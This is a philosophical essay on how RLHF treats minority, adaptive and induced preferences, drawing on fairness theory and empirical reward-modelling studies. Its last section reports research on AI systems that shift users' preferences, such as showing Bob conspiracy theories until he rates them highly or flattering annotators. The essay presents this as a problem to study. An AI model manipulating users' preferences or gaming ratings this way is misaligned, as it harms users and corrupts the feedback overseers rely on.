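Most minority preferences are inoffensive, such as wanting longer answers than most people do. If one reward model serves everyone, people with these preferences may get very little of what they want, partly because of the training that follows.

Suppose 55% of annotators firmly prefer short answers and 45% firmly prefer long ones. The reward model will score short answers only about 0.2 higher. Reinforcement learning then looks for high scores while a penalty keeps the system near its starting point. In the standard version, the ideal result is:

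new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/λ)

Here r is the answer's reward, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. If both lengths were equally likely to begin with and λ is 0.05, the system will give short answers about 98% of the time, even though nearly half of the annotators wanted long ones.

Liking detail is an expensive taste mostly because the developer chose to give everyone the same model, so satisfying the people who have it would burden the majority. Long answers also take a little more computing, and a company could reasonably charge for that. Cohen would say that people who like detail have bad luck in the price of their taste rather than in having it. Their position is like Paul's, whose photography was expensive partly because so few others shared his interest.

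Dworkin would probably not leave them with nothing either. In his auction, everyone has the same amount to spend, so people with unusual tastes get less than they would like but still get something. We can loosely adapt the idea to a shared model by giving each of ten people 100 points to spend across ten kinds of question. Nine of them like short answers and put 10 points on each kind. The tenth likes long answers but cares mainly about medical questions, so she puts all 100 points there. The others have spent only 90 points in total on those questions, so she gets long medical answers and accepts short ones everywhere else. The other nine might bid differently if they saw her plan. Still, giving everyone an equal share doesn't automatically let the majority decide everything.

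Other minority preferences aren't tastes in the relevant sense. A blind user may dislike tables because her screen reader garbles them. Like poor hearing, this is a disadvantage for which others owe compensation, and in Anderson's terms, she needs usable answers to take part as an equal. Her claim doesn't depend on how many annotators share her dislike. Since other annotators would almost certainly outvote her, a developer would have to meet this need with a separate rule rather than rely on the comparisons.

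### What researchers have measured

The most direct test of averaging, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026), used 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred answers of 20 to 35 words, another 60 to 90 words, and the third technical answers of 40 to 60 words. Each group was 80% or 85% consistent. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers trained on three quarters of the raters and tested on the rest.

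They compared one pooled reward model with a method that first sorts raters into three clusters, according to the wording and length of the answers they chose, and then trains a separate reward model for each cluster. These are the shares of choices that each approach predicted correctly:

| Group, as the researchers label it | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| "Minority" (mode 0) | 41.2% | 68.8% |
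| "Majority" (mode 1) | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| "Minority" (mode 2) | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging lets majorities dominate, but their experiment doesn't really test that, because they assigned the same number of raters to every group. The pooled model's accuracy was 46.9% on about 240 test comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance, so the model had apparently learnt almost nothing. A better reading is that conflicting preferences can cancel out and leave a model that serves hardly anyone.

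The separate models' advantage of 21 points is too large to put down to chance, but it may come from how the method places new raters in clusters. It does this using answers the rater has already chosen, and Gopinadh and colleagues don't explain whether they kept those answers separate from the ones they used to test the model. If they didn't, the test included answers that had already been used to place the rater. The clusters also matched the real groups only partly, scoring 0.443 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. The experiment shows how averaging can fail, but not how much real annotators lose by it.

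In an older study with real people, *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 online workers pairs of often toxic comments that differed mainly in the group they mentioned, such as women or Catholics. They asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The researchers used 1,500 pairs on which earlier workers had disagreed most. Each worker judged 20 pairs, giving their own opinion and their guess at the average American's.

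The odds of accepting that a moderator might treat the comments differently were 0.79 times as high for workers whose education had ended with high school as for those with a university degree. Age and politics also mattered. Workers' race and whether they were LGBTQ+ made no significant difference to their own opinions, although both affected their guesses about the average American.

Lerner and colleagues then trained models on the answers of separate groups, such as women or Republicans, let these models vote, and compared the result with a single model trained on all the answers. The voting models were significantly more accurate for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and the single model was never significantly better. For the smallest combination, which had five people, the single model's accuracy was 44.7% and the voting models' was 54.8%, where guessing would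 give 50%.

Giving every group equal weight may not be the main cause of this result. The voting models also did better for some of the largest combinations, including one with 377 people, and combining several models often improves predictions whoever supplied the data. A group's own model didn't reliably predict that group best, so giving people a model made for their demographic group doesn't guarantee that it will fit them. For example, the model trained on White workers' answers was right about non-White workers 58.4% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the model trained on non-White workers' answers, perhaps because there was less data for the second model.

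The models in these tests also learnt people's guesses about the average American rather than their own opinions, because the older data the researchers added contained mostly guesses. Even the opinions were external preferences, since they were about how a moderator should treat other people's comments. On Dworkin's view, they should serve as arguments about fair moderation, and counting them more evenly would still be a mistake.

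### Personalised reward models

If the trouble comes from sharing one set of scores, a developer can give each person her own. A simple way to do this describes every answer by a few features, such as its brevity, warmth and technical detail, and learns how much each person cares about them:

r_i(answer) = w_i1 × brevity + w_i2 × warmth + w_i3 × technical detail

Here r_i is the reward for person i, and w_i1, w_i2 and w_i3 are her weights. Everyone's data help the model recognise brevity or warmth, so only the weights have to come from her. In practice, the model usually finds its own features, which may not have obvious names. Gopinadh and colleagues cite methods by Poddar and colleagues (2024) and Gong and colleagues (2025) that infer hidden variables behind people's choices, so nobody has to label the groups in advance. They also cite work by Guo and colleagues (2024) on adjusting the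 balance between several aims when the system answers, without retraining it.

A new user's first few choices don't reveal much. If someone picks the shorter answer about 73% of the time, her reward gap is about 1, but ten comparisons estimate it with a standard error of about 0.7. Reducing that error to 0.2 takes nearly 130 comparisons, which is more than most users will put up with. Personalised models therefore also use data from similar people. This works well for users with common tastes, but it brings back some of the averaging for users with rare ones, because the model's predictions for them stay close to other people's preferences until they have made enough choices.

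Where personalisation works, the analogy with fairness theory holds again. The annotator who likes plain speech can have it without imposing it on anyone else, and the developer no longer has to decide whether her taste is better. Nor does he have to compare how strongly the detail group and the brevity group care, since neither has to outweigh the other. Reliability still matters, but now because a person whose clicks are erratic will get a model that fits her poorly. The developer may therefore owe her a clearer interface or a setting she can adjust directly.

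A wrong dose in a medical answer is wrong for every user. If an annotator overlooks the error, her personal reward model may still learn that she likes confident answers with a single number. She will then get more answers like that, and will have fewer chances to notice the mistake than if other people's corrections reached her. Developers therefore have good reason to personalise the wording of medical answers but keep one common standard for their facts.

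Personal reward models also don't help with answers that affect third parties. A user who enjoys jokes that belittle her neighbours may want a chatbot to write them, and may then send them to the neighbours. Dworkin's right to moral independence protects what she reads in private, but not what she does to others. Deciding where that boundary lies is the same kind of moral question as before, and giving each user her own reward model doesn't make it easier.

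Somebody also has to choose a default model for people who haven't given any feedback yet, and it will probably resemble the pooled model that personalisation was meant to replace. Many users never change a default, so a minority that has to opt out of one still carries more of the burden than the majority does.

Finally, a personal reward model uses each person's choices to predict what she will want from then on. For the annotator who expects little from doctors, it would learn to favor answers that leave out doctors. No other user would lose anything, so the objections about power over other people would not apply. But she might be the person who most needed advice to see one.

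## Preferences formed under hardship and social pressure

The annotator who expects little from doctors does want answers that leave them out, and she hasn't misread anything. If it still seems wrong to follow her choice, the reason must be how she came to want so little. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person formed or lowered it in response to limited options, and many of them doubt that such preferences have the same authority as others.

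The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. His essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (Elster, 1982) begins with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If we go by the fox's preferences, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

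### Adaptation, learning and upbringing

People change what they want for many reasons, and most of these changes are harmless. Elster considers a farm labourer who earns less than a factory worker but prefers to stay in the countryside. Suppose he moves to a city and comes to like it better. He may have learnt what city life is like, or he may just have got used to it. We could find out by sending him back. If he learnt something, he should still prefer the city. If he adapted, he will soon prefer the countryside again, and a preference that changes with where he lives can't help us decide where he should live. The test isn't perfect, since an addiction can also persist after a move, but it explains why a preference carries more weight when the person has experienced both options.

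People can also change their wants on purpose, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster calls this character planning. If a man who doesn't get a promotion tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, he is misperceiving the situation. If he decides that the top job was never worth having, he has adapted. If he sets out to enjoy the free time that his present job allows, he is planning his character. In Elster's view, the pain of wanting things that are out of reach causes people to adapt without noticing. Adaptation usually makes them think less of what they can't have, while character planning helps them find more to like in what they can have. Adaptation also tends to go too far, so that people end up wanting less than they could get.

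Preferences can adapt to hardship without anyone intending it. Elster thinks that subjects adapt because constant frustration would be unbearable, not because their rulers planned it, although the rulers do benefit from contented subjects. Similarly, no doctor set out to lower the annotator's hopes.

An ordinary upbringing also limits people's options. Someone who grew up with one kind of cooking may love it for life without having given up on anything. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) discusses a related point about ambition from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A child who dreams of being the world's best opera singer usually becomes an adult who doesn't, and this is often good, even if she never noticed the change. So if we distrusted every preference that responds to what is available, we would distrust nearly all of them.

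### Does a bad history discredit a preference?

Elster's main argument concerns the Industrial Revolution. Suppose that it made people richer but also made them want more, so that they ended up less satisfied. With some invented figures for average satisfaction, his example looks like this:

| Society | Judged by pre-industrial preferences | Judged by industrial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Before industry | 10 | 4 |
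| Early industry | 7 | 8 |
| Later, richer industry | 6 | 12 |

In Elster's example, people before industrialisation have the best society they can imagine, and their satisfaction is 10. Afterwards it is 8, and they want a still richer society, but they would be miserable if they had to go back. A utilitarian who only ranks options can't recommend either society, because people's preferences before and after industrialisation favour different ones. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to recommend staying with the first. Elster finds this unacceptable, because people were content partly because they couldn't conceive of anything else, and he doesn't believe that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. The preface to a later edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* adds that if preferences adapted without limit, they would be satisfied whatever we did.

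Elster admits a gap in the argument, since some of the new frustration may have come from unrealistic hopes of getting ahead, and a utilitarian could reasonably disregard that part. The example supports the claim that satisfaction isn't all that matters. But it doesn't show that the villagers' own preferences should have counted for less while they had them, which seems a larger gap.

To reach that conclusion, Elster needs an account of what makes a preference autonomous, and he says openly that he can't provide one. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to provide it. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. He argues that covert influence undermines autonomy, meaning influence that can explain a person's preference only if it stays hidden from them. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream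 during a film. People in the audience then want ice cream and think it's because ice cream is nice. The fox is in the same position, because he couldn't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knew he believed it only because he can't reach them. Character planning is different, because the person knows she is doing it.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that this argument doesn't show that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. Bruckner has also argued that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, so long as the person would endorse them on reflection. That seems right about someone who learns that she took up the violin because her school had no piano, since she may be untroubled and carry on playing. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* takes the middle position that only some adaptive preferences are irrational, because in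 those cases the person has quietly changed what her reasons mean.

But hardship can also produce endorsement. In an example that Colburn takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a wife doesn't want to wash the dishes but wants to be the sort of wife who never has such disobedient wishes. If we ask her to reflect, she will side with obedience. But her upbringing taught her to value obedience, so her dislike of washing the dishes may be the more independent attitude.

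Colburn's account unexpectedly implies that the annotator hasn't adapted as the fox did. She probably knows why she expects little from doctors, and would explain it by describing her appointments. That explanation isn't hidden, and it still accounts for her low expectations after she says it aloud. On this view she has drawn a conclusion from experience, though perhaps too broad a one.

### Judging preferences by their content

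Amartya Sen and Nussbaum were more interested in how deprivation affects people's reports of their own lives than in how a preference arose. Sen's best-known example comes from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. As Begon recounts it, only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition and related illnesses. The women were used to eating last and expected little. A government that relied on these reports would have treated the men first.

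Nussbaum opens her chapter on adaptive preferences with a passage about a doctor upset by the unsanitary women's quarters in a house. The woman who describes his visit says he was wrong to think that the women were in constant pain over it, because "to those with low self-regard, neglect does not seem unjust."

Nussbaum concludes in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some preferences are bad bases for social policy. She and Sen propose looking at people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be, such as being well nourished or moving about safely. Nussbaum thinks we distrust a preference because of its content. Begon reports her example of an Indian women's organisation that made educational videos to show women more of their options. In her view, we regard the women's new preferences as an improvement because the videos encourage self-respect and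 earning a living. If the videos had persuaded women to hide indoors all day, nobody would call that their true preference, however informative the videos were.

This explains our reaction to the videos better than a theory about hidden causes does. But it gives a lot of power to whoever draws up the list of central capabilities. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will agree on the list after careful thought. Begon warns that this reasoning is circular if people's preferences count towards the agreement only when they already value what is on the list.

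### Can outsiders recognise an adaptive preference?

Elster accepts that we can't tell from a preference alone how it formed, but he offers some indirect signs. If a person wants something and knows she is free to have it and free not to, a lack of alternatives can't explain why she wants it. If she also wants many things she can't have, she probably doesn't habitually adjust her wants to what she can get.

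Another sign is a reversal in how someone ranks the options. The fox may lose interest in grapes, but that shouldn't make him prefer strawberries to raspberries if he used to prefer raspberries. Elster imagines someone who, while free, would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free. Resignation to the camp might have left him indifferent between some of these lives, but it gives him no reason to reverse their order. This test requires knowing what the person wanted before her options shrank, and a developer with one set of clicks doesn't know that.

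In a 2011 book on women in poor countries, the philosopher Serene Khader argues that outsiders often see adaptive preferences where there are none. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, describes some typical mistakes. Outsiders may assume that a choice among bad options shows what a person would want if she had better ones. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV infection because refusing her husband would mean losing his income and her physical safety. They may also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

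Khader's objections apply even to Sen's widows. According to Begon, Khader suggests that a widow who gives her food to her children may care more about them than about herself, or may be counting on them to support her later. Either would be a sensible response to circumstances she can't change. These motives may explain why the widows went hungry, but they explain less well why so few described themselves as ill.

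Khader cautiously defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that the person formed under conditions that don't favour flourishing, and that we believe she might give up if she examined it and had better conditions. Khader doesn't require the preference to be irrational or unconscious. She doesn't even claim that the conditions caused it, because she wants to avoid portraying people as mere victims. The reviewer objects that if a woman is only making the best of bad options, nothing is wrong with her preference, and we should say that she made a choice under bad conditions. The objection is fair and suggests checking for bad options first. The annotator might love to see a good doctor but never have found one, in which case her click shows how she ranks the doctors she can get.

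### Does discounting the preference help?

Even if outsiders recognise an adaptive preference correctly, the person may not be grateful when they act on it. Elster mentions a study of American soldiers which found more frustration over promotion in the services where promotion was more likely, perhaps because soldiers with little chance of it had stopped hoping. People who recover their hopes may therefore become less happy, at least until they get some of what they now want.

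Nussbaum tries to limit the risk of paternalism by asking governments to provide capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. She describes Vasanti, who stayed in an abusive marriage for years before leaving and has since formed very firm views about such abuse. Vasanti's change of mind is some evidence that her earlier acceptance wasn't a good guide to what she would value. But she changed her mind after she left, and it would be risky to assume that every woman who stays would come to agree with her.

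Khader wants institutions to start from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing, discuss with people what a good life would be for them, and then work with them on the obstacles. She warns that more income or more choices don't always help. For example, a woman who starts to earn may face more violence at home. The reviewer replies that somebody should then tackle the violence too, since otherwise violent men would decide how much their wives may earn. Both points seem right, and together they mean that ignoring a preference achieves little unless the circumstances behind it also change.

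Begon distinguishes two things people may mean when they call a preference adaptive. One is that it is irrational and a poor guide to the person's own interests. The other is only that it is a poor guide to what she is entitled to. A widow may have good reasons to be satisfied with little food, but her satisfaction is no reason to give the food to someone else. In this second sense, we can set a preference aside when we decide on fair shares without saying that anything is wrong with the person who holds it.

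### Disability as the hard case

Many disabled people say that they are glad of their lives and wouldn't want to be different. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that calling this an adaptive preference, one formed when better options were missing, begs the question by assuming that disability is a misfortune. As Begon reports, Barnes thinks that the capability approach has to treat physical disability as the lack of some basic good, such as bodily health, and so has to dismiss a disabled person's satisfaction as a way of coping.

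Barnes rejects the premise. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), she argues that disability isn't a sub-optimal feature, although having a disability can still be a harm in a restricted sense. She later calls this the mere-difference view. In her reply to criticism from Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, she accuses them of failing to appreciate the special problems of evidence in this debate. These problems affect the theory of adaptive preferences because people who have lived with a disability are among the best witnesses to what it is like. If we dismiss what they say because we already believe that disability is bad, no testimony could correct us. Non-disabled people also formed their preferences around the bodies and options they happened to have, and hardly anyone proposes to discount their fear of deafness for that reason.

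This shifts the burden of proof to outsiders, who need evidence of adaptation beyond the fact that a person likes a life the outsider would hate. It doesn't prove that Barnes is right about disability. Some people may report contentment because they have stopped hoping for things they would enjoy.

Begon's distinction helps with part of the problem. A wheelchair user who is happy to stay at home still has a claim to accessible buildings, and a city can install ramps without implying that she is irrational. The distinction helps less when someone denies that an opportunity matters. Begon contrasts a celibate monk, who sees the value of sexual satisfaction and forgoes it, with an asexual person who considers it unimportant to a flourishing life. We can provide the opportunity whatever the monk chooses. But the asexual person disputes whether it belongs on a list of important opportunities,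 and calling her view adaptive wouldn't answer her objection.

### Whose valuation of an illness should count?

Health agencies face the same dispute when they decide which treatments to pay for. Many of them measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the length of life by a value for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Patients tend to assign higher values to life with an illness than people who only imagine having it. Sackett and Torrance's early comparison, *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public* (1978), found that the public valued life on kidney dialysis at roughly 0.4, while dialysis patients valued it at roughly 0.55.

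The gap is large enough to matter, and its effect depends on the treatment. A cure that replaced ten years on dialysis with ten years in full health would gain 6 quality-adjusted years by the public's valuation and 4.5 by the patients'. But keeping someone alive on dialysis for ten years would gain 4 by the public's valuation and 5.5 by the patients'. An agency that uses the valuations of contented patients therefore has less reason to pay for curing them and more reason to pay for keeping them alive.

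Health agencies differ on whose values to use. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has patients describe their health, but takes the values for those descriptions from the general public. Sweden's agency for pricing medicines has preferred values from people who have the condition.

The argument for following patients' preferences is that patients know what the illness is like. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis*, had dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods repeatedly over a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, which healthy people failed to predict. People who imagine an illness seem to think mostly about what they would lose rather than how they would fill their days a year later.

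The case for relying on the public is partly about money, since taxpayers and insured people bear the cost and any of them could become ill. It also rests on Elster's argument that patients may report a good life because they have stopped expecting a better one. Smith and colleagues (2006) found in *Misremembering colostomies?* that people who once had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that empties the bowel into a bag, valued life with one lower than people who still had it. If current patients had simply learnt that a colostomy isn't so bad, former patients, who have lived both with and without one, should know it too. Patients' valuations seem instead to change with their condition, like the preferences of the labourer who changes his mind each time he moves, although the former patients may also have remembered the experience as worse than it was.

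So neither set of values is a neutral measure. Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002), in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, propose looking at how patients adapt. If a patient has learnt new skills or found other things to do, her life has improved and her higher rating is accurate. We have less reason to accept the rating of someone who denies her symptoms or has forgotten what good health felt like. This distinction is sensible, but a questionnaire that collects one number per patient can't show which kind of adaptation lies behind it.

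### Strain on the responsibility cut

Theories of fairness that hold people responsible for their preferences, but not for their skills, assume that we can tell the two apart, but hardship affects both. The years of rushed appointments that lowered the annotator's hopes may also have left her knowing little about medicine, making it harder for her to tell which answer would help her.

Under Dworkin's test, the annotator is responsible for her preference because she endorses it, while under Cohen's she isn't because she never chose it. But neither test was designed for people who want too little. In the standard examples, someone with an expensive taste asks for more and others wonder whether to provide it, whereas the annotator asks for nothing. Under Dworkin's theory, being easily satisfied at least doesn't reduce her share of resources. Cohen later required that a person would get rid of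 the disadvantage if she could, which, taken literally, excludes anyone who has stopped minding it.

The cut can even make things worse for someone in her position. Suppose her reward gap is −1, meaning she clearly prefers answers without a doctor, and her reliability is only 0.5. An ordinary reward model that assumes a reliability of 1 would infer a gap of −0.5 from her choices. A developer who wants to make up for her low reliability divides by 0.5 and gets −1. This corrects one effect of her poor treatment but doubles the influence of another, her preference for answers without a doctor. If better care would have given her a gap of +1, the correction moves the scores further from what she would have wanted.

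He could avoid this by treating both her low reliability and her low hopes as products of circumstance, but then he needs to know what she would have wanted after a different life, and there may be no single answer. With kinder doctors, she might have become someone who trusts them, or someone who is never ill and has no interest in the subject. And if he can set aside any preference formed in unhappy circumstances, poor and badly treated people will lose more of their say than anyone else.

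### Three ways to treat the annotator's choice

The developer could follow the annotator's choice. This respects what she knows about the doctors near her, but in a shared model it would also affect people whose doctors are good. Even with a personal model, she would stop getting the advice, so nothing would prompt her to find out that a different clinic might take her seriously.

He could discount her choice. The best justification, following Begon, would be that users are entitled to hear when a symptom needs a doctor, even if some of them are satisfied without that advice. This doesn't require him to think her irrational. But it only covers advice that people need for their safety, and a developer could easily stretch it to cover whatever his company would like the chatbot to recommend. Discounting her choice would also lose information. If many annotators react badly to being told to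 see a doctor, perhaps the advice is useless to them as it stands, and an answer that explained how to get a proper examination would be better for everyone.

The developer could instead show her the missing option and ask again. This comes closest to Elster's idea of letting people try alternatives without committing themselves, and to Khader's idea of working out with people what they want. The option has to be concrete, such as a pharmacist who can check the dose without an appointment, or a sentence she can use if a doctor tries to end the visit too soon. If she now prefers the answer with that option, she was probably objecting to advice that lacked one. If she still prefers the short answer, the developer has better evidence that this is what she wants, and less reason to overrule her.

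An annotator who is asked the same question twice may guess that her first answer was unwelcome. Elster notes that people who disagree with a group often conform just to escape the discomfort, so a change of mind may be one more adaptation. The developer should also ask both the annotators who preferred the advice to see a doctor and those who rejected it, and give both groups the same new information. Annotators often choose differently the second time anyway, so if he asked only those who had rejected the advice, many would switch by chance and he would count every switch as a success.

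He can describe a better appointment to her but can't provide one. If the clinics near her are as bad as she remembers, she may read the new answer carefully, believe it, and still have good reason to choose the one that leaves doctors out.

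## Preferences changed by instructions and by AI systems

An induced preference is a preference, or a way of expressing one, that annotation instructions or an AI system produced. The annotator who marks down hedging has an induced preference, because the company that trains on her choices also told her how to choose. By contrast, nobody set out to lower the expectations of the annotator who expects little from doctors.

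### Training people to fit the formula

Developers usually look for a formula that describes how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead kept the formula and tried to make people's choices fit it.

The participants judged short stretches of driving in a simple delivery game. The vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Under one formula, called partial return, people favour the stretch that collects more points. Under another, called regret, they favour the stretch with the better decisions. Regret is the number of points the driver loses by not making the best possible moves.

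Suppose the vehicle starts four moves from its destination. On the coin path, it makes two moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, so it scores −1 and ends up six moves away. On the direct path, it makes two moves towards the destination, scores −2 and ends up two moves away. The coin path's partial return is 1 point higher. But the best possible total from the start is 46 (50 − 4), and the most a driver can get after taking the coin path is 43 (−1 + 50 − 6). The coin path therefore has a regret of 3, and the direct path has none. If beta is 1 and rewards are in game points, people who follow partial return will choose the coin path 73% of the time, and people who follow regret will choose it about 5% of the time. If people follow regret but a developer assumes they follow partial return, the developer could conclude that people dislike coins.

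The researchers tried three ways to move people towards one formula or the other. They showed some participants each path's partial return or regret, without telling them to use it. They taught others to calculate the figure and had them practise with feedback. For a further group, they changed only the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage regret they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

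| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the figure for each path | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Learning to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Learning to calculate it, then judging a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reading a reworded question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

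The training in regret may have failed to carry over to a different game because it tired people. Participants who received it reported more trouble concentrating. People without training also tended to follow regret already, which left less room for the training to shift preferences.

Rewording the question sometimes had an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make people think about where the vehicle would probably end up. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret.

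These results are good evidence that training and displays can change how people answer, and weaker evidence about the effect of wording. The statistical tests compare individual judgements, and each person made dozens of them. With only 9 or 10 people in a group, the tests probably overstate how sure we can be that other people would react the same way. Closer agreement with a formula also didn't always lead to better reward functions. People who learnt partial return followed it closely, but the reward functions the researchers then fitted to their choices performed comparatively poorly.

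### Did people's preferences change, or only their answers?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they try to change only how people turn their reward function into choices, not the reward function itself. This is plausible in their game, because the rules set the value of reaching the destination at 50 points and participants presumably had no strong feelings about the vehicle. They also considered whether the training had merely taught people the rules better, but they argue that their full results count against this.

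But the unchanged reward function in the experiment is the game's scoring system, which the researchers supplied. The experiment doesn't show how similar training would affect preferences people already have, such as how much caution they like in medical advice.

More choices of the same kind couldn't settle this. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that a change in someone's behaviour can be explained by a change in what they want or in how they act on it. For better evidence, the researchers could test people outside the trained task, by inviting them back weeks later to answer the neutral question or by letting them drive the vehicle themselves with no one judging. If people returned to their earlier habits, the training had probably changed only their answers. If they kept using the new criterion where nobody had asked for it, more than their answers had changed, though they might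 only have learnt that coins are rarely worth a detour.

Annotators may have no entirely uninfluenced answer to give. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm they approved of. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that annotation is more like a survey than like measuring a stable quantity, and survey researchers have long known that the wording and order of questions affect the results.

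### The instruction to penalise hedging

A chatbot annotator has no scoring system to refer to, so a developer can only find out how his instruction affected her preferences by measuring it. Suppose he asks a large group of annotators which of two painkiller answers they would rather receive, and 60% choose the longer one, which includes conditions. He then tells a random half of them to penalise hedging, and only 25% of that half choose the longer answer. When the job ends six months later, he asks the same half again which answer they would rather receive, and 40% choose the longer one.

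With a beta of 1, the choice formula converts these shares to reward gaps of about 0.4, −1.1 and −0.4 in favour of the longer answer. The instruction lowered the gap by 1.5 while it applied, and about 0.8 of that drop remained afterwards. Roughly half of the effect disappeared when people no longer had to follow the instruction, so that part was a change in how they answered. The rest looks more like a change in what they want.

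The instruction may not have caused even the lasting part of the change. After six months of reading chatbot answers, people may have noticed for themselves how often disclaimers make the main point hard to find. The developer can check by having the uninstructed half read just as many answers. If they also drop to 40%, reading caused the change, and the new preference is better informed than the old one. If they stay at 60%, the instruction caused it, and people now dislike hedging because they were paid to mark it down.

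The company may still train on the instructed clicks, which is their purpose under the extension model. But it can't cite them as proof that users dislike caution or use them to check whether the instruction was a good idea. For either purpose, it needs answers to a separate question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly propose collecting several datasets, each under a different formula. In their example, preferences based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while preferences based on regret show that buying the ticket was a bad idea. An annotator could likewise mark which answer fits the instructions and, separately, which one she would want.

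### When the system changes the person

Like an instruction sheet, a chatbot can influence everyone who uses it, including the people whose ratings will train the next version. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

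The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning can't describe this, because it gives a person one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it vary:

R_θ(s, a, s′)

This is the reward for an action a that turns situation s into situation s′, as judged by a person in the mental state θ (theta). Her mental state includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action by the system can change both the situation and θ, so two versions of the same person may disagree about which policy, or overall way of behaving, is best for the system. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the standards of every version of the person that could arise.

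Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. The Bob who has never seen them would give each exposure −100. Once exposed, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives each further exposure +100. If the system stops, he returns to his old self. Suppose that a day without conspiracy theories is worth 0 to both versions of him, and compare two policies over ten days:

| Who judges | Never show them | Show them every day |
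|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −1,000 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 0 | +1,000 |
| Bob as he is on each day | 0 | +800 |

Bob's later ranking of the policies is the reverse of his initial one, and both rankings are consistent. So the system's designers have to decide which ranking to use.

### Which of Bob's preferences should the system serve?

Serving Bob's current preferences on each day favours showing him the theories, because one bad day leads to nine good ones. This is true even though the rule sounds respectful, since Bob is the one living through each day. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to following this rule. They also prove more generally that, in simple cases where the change in preferences is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the person's average satisfaction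 afterwards would be higher than anything the system could achieve without it.

Shortening how far ahead the system plans removes some of these incentives but creates others. In Bob's case, exposure brings a benefit only from the third day, so a system that plans one day at a time would not expose him. But such a system would choose clickbait, which gets attention immediately but reduces trust later. YouTube looked into planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

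Final preferences have the advantage of hindsight, since people often understand their lives better afterwards. But they are also the easiest to manipulate, because the system is scored by what Bob thinks after it has influenced him. Even a single exposure would score +100. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to this rule, because an annotator judges an answer only after reading it. She can therefore prefer an answer because it flatters her, sounds authoritative or hides what would have put her off. The comparison is loose, as reading one answer seldom changes anyone's lasting preferences, but it fits the finding that annotators are more likely to miss errors in assertive answers.

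Following Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he started out sceptical. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers measured his preferences, the system would keep him one and pull him back whenever he began to have doubts. Measuring again wouldn't necessarily help, since he would repeat the preference that the system had maintained. Following initial preferences can also lead a system to change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he is a poet, he will hate it and rate every further day −10. A system that serves his initial preferences would persuade him to become a poet and then keep him one.

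Developers could instead try to avoid influencing people's preferences. One way is to judge each day by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system didn't exist. This protects Bob but not the poet, whose ambition would have lasted anyway. A stricter rule forbids anything that alters how a person's preferences would have developed, but it also rules out most good teaching and therapy.

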